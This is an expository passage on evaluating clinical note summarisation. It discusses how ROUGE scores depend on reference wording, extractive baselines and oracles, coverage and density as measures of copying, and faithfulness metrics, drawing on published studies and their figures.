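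If a program reported every fact in the physician's summary that the notes support, and nothing else, its precision would be 1.00, its recall 0.19 and its F1 only 0.32, measured in facts instead of words. It could raise its recall by adding likely follow-up advice missing from the notes, because some of those guesses would match the physician's summary. To test summarising alone, an evaluator can remove the discharge plan from the reference or give the program the orders and results that the physician had.

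### Summaries written for the purpose

A writer who works from the same text as the program cannot accidentally add facts from elsewhere, and instructions can settle what to include, but the wording still varies between writers. Savery, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2020) measured this variation while building the MEDIQA-AnS collection, described in *Question-driven summarization of answers to consumer health questions*. Two subject experts summarised web pages that answered health questions from the public, selecting pieces of the text for an extractive summary and rewriting it in simpler, shorter sentences for an abstractive one. For some questions both experts summarised the same passages, so the researchers could score one expert's summaries against the other's.

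| Type of summary | ROUGE-2 between experts | ROUGE-L between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive, one document | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Abstractive, one document | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Extractive, several documents | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Abstractive, several documents | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Two people writing extractive summaries only have to agree on which passages to keep. If they choose mostly the same ones, nearly all their bigrams match. In abstractive summaries, they can agree completely about the content and still word every sentence differently.

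So an abstractive system as good as a second expert should score about 0.28 on ROUGE-2 for this material, rather than close to 1. A system trained on one writer's summaries can score higher by learning that writer's habits, without being any better. Even so, an abstractive system that scores 0.28 may already match a human expert, while an extractive system that scores 0.50 against extractive references would be well below expert level.

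An extract can also score higher than a second expert's abstract when the reference is abstractive. Savery and colleagues scored the experts' extracts against the abstractive summaries of the same documents and got a ROUGE-2 of 0.64, compared with 0.28 between two abstracts. Some of this advantage comes from length, because the extracts averaged 133 words and the abstracts 83, and the researchers describe their ROUGE as recall-oriented. But BLEU, a word-overlap score that penalises surplus words, was also higher for the extracts, at 0.41 compared with 0.19. Another reason may be that the same expert often wrote both versions and kept any source wording that was already clear.

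These were web pages for patients, and clinical notes full of abbreviations might give different figures. The gap between copied and rewritten summaries should remain, because it results from how they are made. Physicians' notes can score even lower against a specially written reference. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' handoff notes scored 0.088 on ROUGE-2 against the study's own annotations, which followed a different pattern from the physicians' usual notes.

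The human summary is not always the better text either. In *WangLab at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (2023), three physicians compared consultation notes and on average slightly preferred those from a language model to the human-written references. They chose an overall favourite rather than judging readability, and they often disagreed. More recently, three graduate students in computational linguistics rated general summaries for *References Matter* without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, Claude 3.5 averaged 4.75 for coherence and 4.82 for fluency, compared with 4.54 and 4.70 for the human writers. When a candidate reads better than the reference, the improved wording lowers its ROUGE score.

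### Using several references

With more references, a candidate summary has more chances to match an acceptable wording, and one writer's habits matter less. However, on the news articles in *References Matter*, ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one, when each summary kept its highest ROUGE score across the references. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context, so it depends less on exact wording. Averaging the ROUGE scores gave steadier rankings than keeping the highest, especially with many references.

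Steadier rankings do not necessarily match readers' opinions more closely. Extra references improved the metrics' correlation with human ratings of individual summaries for the older news systems, but for current language models on other kinds of text they made no difference or slightly weakened an already poor correlation.

Paying five clinicians to summarise every hospital stay would exceed most budgets. Keszthelyi and colleagues doubt that a single agreed "gold standard" exists, given the cost of writing one and the disagreements about what belongs in it. Consultation notes are short enough to make several references practical, and *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) scored the same notes against the original clinician's version, edited versions and notes written by the evaluators. References edited from a machine's draft, such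 as the final records in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, are even cheaper but tend to keep the machine's wording.

A language model can also produce variants of one reference, as in the X-ray study. Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring against several equivalent versions and reporting how much the scores and rankings change. Using several versions reduces the effect of wording, but they all leave out whatever the original left out.

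### A checklist of facts

*Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) proposes a reference that doesn't rely on one clinician to decide what belongs in it. A clinician listens to the recording of a consultation and lists every fact discussed, marking each as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. "Headache" might be one item, with "1 day" beneath it. When two clinicians made lists for the same ten mock consultations, one recorded more detail, so 78% of that clinician's items appeared in the other's list, compared with 94% the other way round.

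The researchers then made checklists for 20 real consultations and generated notes for them with BART, the 2019 language model. Three clinicians used the checklists to mark which facts each note included and which of its statements were correct. The researchers averaged the recall and precision from these marks and compared the average with automatic scores, which they calculated first with the original clinician's note as the reference and then with the text of the checklist.

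| Metric | Rank correlation, clinician's note as reference | Rank correlation, checklist as reference |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| BERTScore | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Using the checklist as the reference brought all these metrics closer to the clinicians' judgements. Some of the gain was probably built in, since the clinicians judged the notes by the same checklist. When they later listened to the recordings, they changed about 4% of their verdicts on whether a statement was correct, mostly from incorrect to correct, so the checklist was a reasonable stand-in for the consultation. But the study covered only 20 consultations, and newer models have replaced BART. Dua and colleagues have since automated a similar fact-by-fact comparison, though they match the facts directly instead of using the list as a reference for ROUGE.

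A checklist for a ten-minute consultation had 56 items on average and took about an hour to write. The same checklist can be reused for every system tested afterwards, but writing one for a hospital stay with a dozen or more notes would take far longer.

The clinicians judged facts rather than readability, and a checklist is a poor reference for readable prose. Savkov and colleagues joined the checklist items into a single string, so the metrics compared each note with a series of clipped phrases. A note in the same clipped style would match more of that string than one that stated the same facts in full sentences.

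## Setting extractive baselines and reading their scores

Even with carefully chosen references, a ROUGE-1 of 0.27 means little by itself. Researchers therefore score a few simple copying methods, called extractive baselines, on the same notes and references. One such baseline copies the first three sentences of the notes. If a language model doesn't outscore it, the model's ROUGE score is no evidence that it summarises well. The size of any lead also depends on how much of the reference the physicians copied from the notes.

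### How each baseline chooses its sentences

Suppose the source notes for the pneumonia patient consist of five sentences:

1. Patient seen at bedside, no acute distress.
2. Admitted with community acquired pneumonia and hypoxia.
3. Continue ceftriaxone for community acquired pneumonia.
4. Community acquired pneumonia improving, continue ceftriaxone.
5. Discharged home in stable condition.

The reference is again "Admitted with community acquired pneumonia, treated with ceftriaxone, discharged home." Because the notes are short, each baseline copies only two sentences.

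The random baseline draws sentences at random until the summary reaches a set length. A single draw may score high by chance, so it is best to average the scores of many draws. The ten possible sentence pairs here have an average ROUGE-1 of 0.45.

The first-sentences baseline, which many papers call Lead-3, copies the opening sentences of the notes, usually three. It does well on news because articles open with the main facts. Here the first two sentences score 0.42 because one of them is a routine remark.

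TextRank and LexRank look for the most typical sentences. They score the similarity of each pair of sentences by the words the two share. They then rank a sentence highly if it resembles many other highly ranked sentences, repeating the calculation until the ranks settle. Search engines have used the same method, PageRank, to rank web pages by their links. The top sentences are copied into the summary until it reaches the length limit. Sentences 3 and 4 share five of their six words, so they rank highest. The summary therefore mentions ceftriaxone twice and leaves out the admission and the discharge. It scores 0.36, which is worse than the average random pair.

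A trained sentence selector learns from examples which sentences to keep. People have rarely marked these sentences by hand, so researchers usually use ROUGE scores to choose them. Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring optimal granularity for extractive summarization of unstructured health records*, scored each sentence of the daily notes by its ROUGE-2 against the physician's discharge summary. They marked the highest-scoring sentences as correct, stopping once the selection passed 1,200 characters, the average length of a summary. They then trained a language model on 22,641 cases to predict these marks. For new patients, the model needs only the notes and not a discharge summary, so a hospital could use it.

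The greedy extractive oracle does use the reference to choose sentences. It starts with the sentence that scores highest alone, then adds whichever sentence raises the score most, and stops when every addition would lower it. In the example, it starts with sentence 2, which scores 0.59. Adding sentence 5 raises the score to 0.64, while adding 3 or 4 instead would lower it to 0.52. Any third sentence would lower the score to 0.57 or less, so the oracle stops.

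| Baseline | Sentences copied | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Average of all ten pairs | 0.45 |
| First two sentences | 1 and 2 | 0.42 |
| TextRank or LexRank | 3 and 4 | 0.36 |
| Greedy oracle | 2 and 5 | 0.64 |

The highest-scoring extract leaves out the antibiotic, which most clinicians would want to know about. Sentence 3 would add six words but only one new match, because sentence 2 already covers the pneumonia.

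### Reading the oracle's score

The oracle estimates how well a program could do by copying sentences if it always knew which ones to pick. Hospitals can't use it because it needs the finished summary to make those choices. Published tables often list it alongside the real systems, so readers can mistake it for one of them.

Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Lay Language Summarization of Biomedical Scientific Reviews*, tested programs that turn the abstracts of medical reviews into plain-language summaries for the public. The trained selector, the only copying method usable in practice, had a ROUGE-1 of 0.27, while the best version of BART, which rewrites the text, had 0.53. The oracle also copies sentences and scored 0.54, but it needs the reference summary to choose them.

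They also applied the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the years of schooling a text requires from the length of its sentences and words. The oracle's extracts scored 14.9, the original abstracts 14.7 and BART's summaries 13.6. By this measure, picking the best-matching sentences did not make the text easier to read. However, the formula does not include readers' judgements, and these were research abstracts rather than clinical notes.

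A rewriting program can also score higher than the oracle. Shing and colleagues point out that such a program can put the content of earlier notes into the format of a discharge summary, which selecting sentences cannot do. They add that programs often split clinical notes into sentences badly, and the oracle can only choose from those sentences.

### Why copying can outrank rewriting

ROUGE recall is roughly the share of the reference's content that the summary covers, multiplied by the share of the reference's wording that it keeps for that content. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

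| Reference | Summary | Content covered | Wording kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the notes | Extract | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Close to the notes | Rewritten | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Heavily reworded | Extract | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Heavily reworded | Rewritten | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the physician who wrote the reference stayed close to the notes' wording, the extract scores twice as high as the rewritten summary, despite missing half the content. When the physician reworded nearly everything, the rewritten summary scores higher, although neither program's output has changed. The extract scores higher as long as the reference keeps more than 30% of the notes' wording, because at 30% its score is 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, the same as the rewritten summary's.

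The share of wording that the rewriting program keeps can also change. If the program learned the hospital's usual phrases and kept 40%, it would score 0.40 and have the higher score in both cases.

The product is an approximation that assumes every fact takes the same number of words and ignores chance matches. It also leaves out precision. The surplus words in each copied sentence would lower a real extract's precision, and therefore its F1 score.

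### How much physicians copy

Ando and colleagues studied 24,641 admissions to internal medicine departments at five Japanese hospitals. A preliminary experiment suggested that physicians had copied and pasted 20–31% of the sentences in discharge summaries. Much of the rest could not have been copied. For example, "recovered well after the surgery" condenses many daily entries. The researchers note that Japanese physicians don't dictate these summaries, which may lead to more copying than in other countries.

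Their trained selector had a ROUGE-1 of 0.32 but a ROUGE-2 of only 0.025. They reported recall, so a selector that found all the copied sentences should have had a ROUGE-2 of about 0.2 or more. This one probably missed most of them. When the researchers cut sentences into short units with a single medical meaning, such as "pneumonia was relieved", ROUGE-1 rose to 0.36 but ROUGE-2 only to 0.031.

In the brief hospital courses that Adams and colleagues collected in New York, the amount of copying varies within a single paragraph. Because of the pasted opening line described earlier, the oracle's first sentence contributes about half of its final score. After that, the best remaining sentence is only slightly better than many others, so a trained selector has little basis for choosing among them. Their selector typically chose the seventh-best available sentence at the first step, but the 42nd-best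 by the fifth. In terms of the product above, an extract keeps nearly all the wording of the opening line and very little of what follows.

### Why repetition misleads LexRank

TextRank and LexRank treat repeated content as important. This usually works for news, where several reports of one event repeat its main facts. But in hospital notes, text is often repeated because someone copied it from the previous day's note. Adams and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which clinicians typed only 18% of the text in a typical note. They copied 46%, and the other 36% came from elsewhere in the record, such as medication lists.

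In the New York data, 23% of the source sentences were exact repeats of earlier ones. The researchers stopped every baseline from choosing the same sentence twice, but lightly edited copies remained. The most repeated text included names, dates and imported data that few summaries need. Imported lists tend to lack full stops, so the program treats a whole list as one long sentence, with more words that can match those in other sentences. The sentences LexRank chose averaged 26 words, compared with 11 for the notes as a whole.

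A sentence's LexRank score correlated at only 0.29 with its word overlap with the reference. Repetition was a better guide for individual medical terms. The more often a disease, drug or procedure appeared in the notes, the more likely the physician was to include it.

| Method, New York hospital courses | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| LexRank | 0.18 | 0.05 |
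| Trained selector | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Oracle that ignores repetition | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Greedy oracle | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Oracle using other patients' summaries | 0.58 | 0.29 |

LexRank scores barely higher than random selection. Repetition also explains the gap between the first two oracles in the table. One takes the sentences with the highest individual scores, even if they repeat the same information, whereas the greedy oracle counts only words it has not already matched.

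The last oracle replaces each sentence of the reference with a similar one from another patient's hospital course. It uses nothing from the patient's own notes, yet its ROUGE-1 is higher than the greedy oracle's. When Adams and colleagues built another oracle that could choose sentences from either the patient's notes or other patients' summaries, 82% came from other patients' summaries. These oracles used the reference to select sentences, so they could pick patients with similar problems. Even so, physicians at one hospital evidently share much of their phrasing, and a program that reproduces it can gain many matches without using any information about the patient.

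### Baseline scores on MIMIC-IV

*A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (2026) compares a new extractive model with two older methods on 500 brief hospital courses from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records from Boston. The new model is the trained selector in the table, which adds ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L to the ROUGE-1 scores given earlier.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
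|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 0.206 | 0.071 | 0.135 |
| TextRank | 0.135 | 0.033 | 0.079 |
| Trained selector | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.139 |

TextRank scores well below the first-three-sentences baseline, as one would expect if the text is repetitive. The selector leads clearly on ROUGE-1 but barely on the other two measures, perhaps because the extra text it copied added more matching words but few more matching phrases.

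The selector was trained on PubMed research articles and not on clinical notes, so a version trained on hospital records might do better. On the chest X-ray reports, 76% of its extracts were exactly the first three sentences, which helps explain why those two methods tied there. Human annotators checked ten summaries of each kind for correct findings, correct negation and omissions, but did not rate readability.

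These figures are not directly comparable with those of language models tested elsewhere, because the notes and references were different. The summaries in *Automated generation of discharge summaries* had a ROUGE-1 of 0.25 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.06, no better than the selector, but copying might have scored 0.10 or 0.40 on the same notes and references. The six models that Xu and colleagues tested in Lausanne had no extractive baseline for comparison either. A hospital can easily add one, because copying the first three sentences takes a few lines of code.

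### Extracts compared with generative models

*ACI-BENCH* (2023) tested programs that write a visit note from the transcript of a consultation. Copying the transcript gave a ROUGE-L of 0.405, well above the 0.293 scored by LED, a generative model designed for long documents, even though the researchers had fine-tuned LED (trained it further) on notes of this kind. On MEDCON, a measure of shared medical concepts, the two were almost equal, with 0.333 for copying and 0.327 for LED.

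An unedited transcript is useless as a summary because it is as long as the conversation and still reads as speech. Its high score mainly shows how weak LED's notes were. BART, fine-tuned to write the note one section at a time, scored 0.486 in the same table. Looking at only one of the two generative models would give the wrong impression of how copying compares with rewriting.

In other studies, extractive summaries scored no higher than abstractive ones. *Knowledge-Infused Abstractive Summarization of Clinical Diagnostic Interviews*, a 2021 study of mental health interviews, reported that its own method had 48% higher ROUGE-L recall than both a plain extractive program and a plain abstractive one, so those two must have scored about the same.

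*A Method to Automate the Discharge Summary Hospital Course for Neurology Patients* (2023) compared TextRank with programs based on BART, which scored higher on all three parts of the task. TextRank still scored a ROUGE-2 of 0.289 on the history of the present illness, several times LexRank's score on the New York hospital courses. The researchers took this as a sign that physicians had copied much of that part from their notes. So heavy copying raises an extractive summary's score, but a generative model that reproduces the same phrases can still score higher.

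In clinical research, usable extracts therefore don't seem to beat generative models often, but few studies have tested both, and the generative models in these three comparisons are several years old. Among the newer studies, neither the Lausanne work nor *Automated generation of discharge summaries* included an extractive baseline, and the 2026 MIMIC-IV table has no generative model. Whether copying can outscore a current language model on hospital notes is still largely untested.

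Naemi and Sahafi (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization*, gave 16 language models an "extractive" and an "abstractive" instruction for the same 30,000 notes. All 16 scored higher with the extractive instruction. ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.535 to 0.736 with the extractive instruction and from 0.311 to 0.435 with the abstractive one.

The models wrote both kinds of summary. The extractive instruction specified at least 300 words in language close to the original, followed by a section-by-section version with the bullet points copied word for word. The abstractive one specified 200 words and a few lists. The extractive summaries were probably much longer as well as closer to the notes. The paper doesn't explain where the reference summaries came from, and if they were the notes themselves, the scores would mainly measure how much text each model copied.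 Clinicians helped to refine the instructions but did not systematically assess the summaries.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

A hospital can give a language model only a written instruction (a prompt) or fine-tune it on the hospital's own summaries. In *ACI-BENCH*, the fine-tuned BART learned the headings in the notes, such as "CHIEF COMPLAINT", and stock phrases for normal examination results. GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned, had the highest MEDCON score but matched the format of the notes less well and had lower ROUGE scores than BART.

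Putting a few examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Nagar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *uMedSum*, tested this on radiology reports, consultations and health questions from patients. They had no purely extractive system. Their own method starts with a summary from a language model, removes statements that the source does not support, and then inserts, unchanged, up to two important source sentences that the summary does not cover. The table gives ROUGE-Lsum for GPT-4.

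| Method | Radiology reports | Consultations | Patient questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Instruction with examples | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Key details first, with examples | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus copied sentences | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Full uMedSum (removal and copying) | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Giving GPT-4 examples doubled the score on consultations and raised it by more than half on radiology reports. The summaries probably did not contain more information, because QuestEval, which measures how much of the source's information a summary retains, fell slightly on all three kinds of text (from 0.36 to 0.34 on radiology reports, for instance). The score most likely rose because GPT-4 learned the wording, length and format of the references from the examples.

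Adding copied sentences lowered ROUGE on radiology reports and patient questions. It apparently raised the consultation score from 0.56 to 0.88, a gain that is hard to believe from two extra sentences. With a smaller model, Llama 3, the same step lowered the consultation score from 0.31 to 0.25, so the 0.88 needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Two orthopaedic surgeons then compared summaries of radiology reports by full uMedSum and by GPT-4 with examples, without knowing which method had produced each one. They gave an overall preference and did not rate readability separately. They had no preference in straightforward cases. Where a summary contained invented statements or lacked important ones, they chose uMedSum 46% of the time and GPT-4 with examples 8%, although uMedSum had the lower ROUGE score (0.25 against 0.30). These percentages match six and one out of 13, so there may have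 been very few such cases.

Copied sentences can also make a summary clumsier. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 summarised a chest X-ray in a single sentence about the lungs. The program then placed a copied sentence before it, about the radiologist's comparison of the image with one from earlier the same day. A doctor has to read this before reaching the findings.

Fine-tuning on local summaries does not guarantee good content either. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* found in 2024 that fine-tuned Mistral and Zephyr models often included diagnoses, drugs or procedures that were not in the notes and left out important ones recorded there. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

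A hospital can compare a fine-tuned model with a prompted one more fairly by putting some of its own notes and summaries in the prompt. It can also add a baseline that copies the summary of another patient with a similar diagnosis, chosen without looking at the reference. If this baseline scores nearly as well as the fine-tuned model, much of that model's score probably comes from the hospital's usual phrasing.

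## Testing whether a score rewards copying

A program that copies sentences may outscore one that rewrites them because it picks better content, or only because the reference summary uses the notes' wording. Baseline scores alone don't show which. To find out, an evaluator has to measure how much each summary copies, then vary the amount of copying while keeping the content the same and check whether the score changes.

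### Coverage and density

The two usual measures of copying come from *NEWSROOM* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), which describes a collection of 1.3 million news articles and their summaries. The paper's program starts at the first word of a summary and finds the longest run of words from there that also appears in the source. It marks that run as a copied fragment and continues from the next word. A word that appears nowhere in the source counts as new.

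Coverage = (1/n) Σ f

Density = (1/n) Σ f²

Here n is the number of words in the summary, f is the length of a copied fragment, and Σ sums over all the copied fragments. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, counting words outside any fragment as zero.

Suppose a 20-word summary contains two copied fragments of five words each, and its other ten words are new. Coverage is (5 + 5)/20 = 0.5 and density is (25 + 25)/20 = 2.5. If the ten copied words form a single fragment instead, coverage is still 0.5 but density is 100/20 = 5.

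A single shared word also counts as a fragment. The notes from a hospital stay run to thousands of words and contain nearly every common word, so even a thoroughly rewritten summary has high coverage. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) measured coverage at the New York hospital where Adams had led the 2021 study. It was 0.88 for clinicians' brief hospital courses and 0.95 for those written by a language model. The densities were much further apart, at 12 and 39.

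Density is therefore more useful for hospital notes, but its maximum is the length of the summary, so density comparisons are fair only between summaries of similar length.

### Three tests

The most direct test compares two summaries that give the same facts, one copied and one reworded. Suppose the notes for a patient on furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, read "Furosemide 40 mg twice daily, weight down 3 kg since admission." The copied summary is "Furosemide 40 mg twice daily, weight down 3 kg." The reworded one is "Lost 3 kg on furosemide 40 mg twice a day."

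One clinician might write a reference close to the notes: "Treated with furosemide 40 mg twice daily, weight down 3 kg." Another might write "Lost 3 kg with furosemide 40 mg twice a day."

| Summary | Coverage | Density | ROUGE-1, reference close to the notes | ROUGE-1, reworded reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 1.00 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Reworded | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

ROUGE rewards copying here only when the clinician who wrote the reference also copied, so an evaluator should measure the density of the references as well as the candidates. A proper test needs many patients, and a clinician to confirm that both summaries in each pair give the same facts. If there is no time to write matched pairs, the evaluator can group existing summaries by how many of the reference's facts they contain, then check whether the denser summaries in each group score higher.

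Another test is to shuffle a summary's sentences. The clinicians' hospital courses in the 2023 study averaged about 12 sentences and 211 words. A text of that size has 210 bigrams, of which 11 span two sentences. If a program's summary matched the reference exactly and its sentences were then shuffled, ROUGE-1 would stay at 1.00 and ROUGE-2 would be at least 199/210, or 0.95, but a reader might find the result hard to follow. Careful rewording, by contrast, can leave a text just as readable while ROUGE falls sharply, as it did in the pneumonia example. It would help to ask clinicians to read the shuffled versions too, because some hospital courses are lists of separate problems whose order hardly matters.

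The third test applies to a program trained to raise its ROUGE score. The evaluator records ROUGE, density and readers' readability ratings before and after training. If ROUGE and density rise but the readability ratings don't, the program has probably gained its points by copying. If ROUGE rises and density stays the same, the gain came from something else, such as better content, greater length or use of the references' stock phrases.

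### Copied and reworded references in news

Grusky and colleagues ran a test similar to the first one. They divided their articles into three groups by how much the human-written summary had copied from the article, then scored several summarisation methods on each group, including a pointer-generator network.

| Method | ROUGE-1, mostly copied references | ROUGE-1, mixed references | ROUGE-1, mostly reworded references |
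|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| TextRank | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Pointer-generator | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Fully abstractive model | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Copying the first three sentences scored far higher than the pointer-generator when the references were mostly copied, and slightly lower when they were mostly reworded. The three groups contained different articles, so some of the change may come from their content. The abstractive model was poor, so its scores are weak evidence about rewriting in general.

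Crowd workers also rated summaries of 60 of the articles, 20 from each group. Three people judged each summary on four qualities, two of which concern readability: fluency (well-written, grammatical sentences) and coherence (sentences that make sense together).

| Method | ROUGE-1, all groups | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 0.31 | 4.13 | 4.08 |
| TextRank | 0.23 | 3.87 | 3.86 |
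| Extractive oracle | 0.88 | 3.09 | 3.06 |
| Fully abstractive model | 0.06 | 2.66 | 2.50 |

The oracle had by far the highest ROUGE score, yet raters put it below most of the real systems. This oracle extracts every fragment that the article shares with the reference, even single words, and joins them in the reference's order, whereas the greedy oracle in the previous section selects whole sentences. Its output has gaps where the human writer used words that aren't in the article.

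The oracle's summaries and the first-three-sentences summaries both consist entirely of copied words, so both have a coverage of 1. But three consecutive sentences form one unbroken fragment, which gives the highest density possible, and raters liked these summaries best. They seem to have objected to text pieced together from separate passages rather than to copying, so a high density does not in itself mean that a summary reads badly.

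### Training a model to raise ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, ran most of the before-and-after test on news articles. They first trained a model in the usual way, to predict each next word of the human-written summaries, and then trained it further to raise its ROUGE-L score. For each article, the model wrote one summary by always choosing the likeliest next word and another by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. The training made the random summary's words more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less likely if it had the lower one. A third version combined both kinds of training.

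For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 on readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 0.383 | 0.148 | 0.355 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only, after the first stage | 0.412 | 0.158 | 0.391 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
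| Both combined | 0.399 | 0.158 | 0.369 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but was by far the least readable. Its summaries tended to break into fragments towards the end. One about a Formula One race included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but still had a ROUGE-1 of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary model's summary of the same article. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the target instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

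This is strong evidence that a program's ROUGE score can rise while its summaries become harder to read. It is weaker evidence about copying, because Paulus and colleagues did not report how much each version copied. The fragments suggest that the model was adding a few more matching words wherever it could. The combined training raised both ROUGE and readability, so the harm came from training for ROUGE with nothing to keep the sentences whole.

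### ROUGE and fluency across 13 news systems

If ROUGE tracks readability at all, it might do so best among extractive systems, whose sentences are already well formed. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) collected summaries of 100 news articles from ten abstractive and three extractive systems. Five people rated each summary, and the researchers correlated the ratings with ROUGE scores.

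| Systems | Correlation with fluency | Correlation with coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten abstractive | 0.04–0.07 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Three extractive | 0.13–0.14 | 0.15–0.17 |

Each range covers ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The correlation is stronger for the extractive systems, but even a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings. When the researchers correlated rankings of the systems instead of scores, the figures rose to 0.42–0.48 for extractive systems and 0.28–0.32 for abstractive ones. The extractive figures are not very reliable because there were only three extractive systems to rank.

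Many of the abstractive systems hardly rewrote the articles they summarised. Kryściński and colleagues also scored each system's summaries using the first three sentences of the article as the reference. Against those sentences, the abstractive systems had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.52 to 0.70, compared with 0.40 to 0.42 against the human-written summaries. An evaluator can run the same check on hospital notes by scoring each system's summaries against the opening of the notes, where the copied history often appears.

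Adams and colleagues cite 2022 research which found that large language models copied less text than earlier systems when summarising news. It is unclear whether copying still raises these models' ROUGE scores on clinical text, because the MIMIC-IV comparison of 16 models and the uMedSum experiments in the previous section support different answers.

### The case for copying in medicine

The exact dose, date or test result may be the reason someone reads a medical summary, whereas a news reader loses little if a summary changes "about 300" to "several hundred". Xu and colleagues argue that medical text should keep its specialised terms unchanged, because paraphrasing them can introduce ambiguity or error. If they are right, a score that favours the original wording partly rewards something clinicians need.

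Copying also makes a summary less likely to contain invented statements. Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 summaries by the abstractive news systems and found that 60 contained statements inconsistent with the article. Those systems are long out of date, but Shing and colleagues observed in 2021 that most work on clinical summarisation had been extractive because of this risk. They also considered it better for a clinical program to extract too much than too little, since a clinician can skip irrelevant sentences but can't see what was left out.

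The 2023 New York study gives some support from clinicians. Six practising doctors checked 29 hospital courses about patients with HIV and complicated histories. LED, a 2020 model that the researchers had trained on the hospital's own summaries, wrote the hospital courses. The researchers highlighted each diagnosis, drug, procedure or action, and the doctors marked whether it was correct according to the notes. They found errors in 18% of these items. Sentences with higher coverage had fewer errors (correlation magnitude 0.46). The doctors did not rate readability.

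### Copied lines that mislead

The protection depends on the kind of error. Adams and colleagues separated items that were not in the notes, items with incorrect details, and items missing a detail the reader needed.

| Error | Share of items | Strength of correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the notes | 4% | 0.39 |
| Incorrect details | 11% | 0.25 |
| Missing details | 3% | 0.02 |

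Sentences with more copied words had fewer fabrications but were no less likely to leave out an important detail. Incorrect details were the most common error, and the clinicians judged 57% of them critical, meaning they could harm the patient's present or future treatment.

Some of the errors were copied word for word. One summary included the line "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note, although the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge. Another listed the patient as being on day 2 of 9 of pneumonia treatment. That may have been true when someone wrote it, but a reader of the discharge summary can't tell when that was.

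Other errors came from combining correct details wrongly. A patient had two urinary catheters at different times, and one drained 500 ml at once. The summary attributed this to the wrong catheter. Each part of the sentence was in the notes, so it would have had high coverage. The study also cites Zhang and colleagues (2022), who dispute the common belief that extractive summaries are always faithful, because sentences taken from different places can contradict or distort one another.

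These mistakes affect readability as well as accuracy. For example, the line "given history, it appears that this has been longstanding" is grammatical, but the clinician who marked it couldn't tell which of the patient's problems it referred to.

### Faithfulness metrics and copied text

Researchers can use ROUGE to measure how closely a summary resembles the reference and a separate metric to measure its faithfulness to the source notes, but many faithfulness metrics also favour copied text. Adams and colleagues tested several of them against the clinicians' error marks on all 245 sentences of the 29 summaries, but did not test ROUGE.

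BARTScore, which uses a language model to measure how probable a summary sentence is given the matching part of the notes, had the highest correlation of the existing metrics, at 0.54. CTC, which estimates how many words are made up, reached 0.51, and a metric that tests whether the notes logically support the sentence reached 0.45. Coverage, which uses neither a language model nor medical knowledge, reached 0.46.

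The researchers then adapted these three metrics to clinical text, expecting them to improve. The metrics' average correlation instead fell from 0.50 to 0.48 with one round of adaptation and to 0.47 with two. The adapted versions depended less on how much of a sentence was copied, which was a disadvantage on these summaries because LED copied so heavily that the amount of copying was a good guide to the errors.

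On the quarter of sentences with the least copying, the order reversed, with a correlation of only 0.30 for the original BARTScore and 0.42 and 0.43 for the adapted versions. The correlation for coverage fell even more. So a metric that looks reliable on summaries that copy heavily may be much less reliable on those of a current language model, which copies less.

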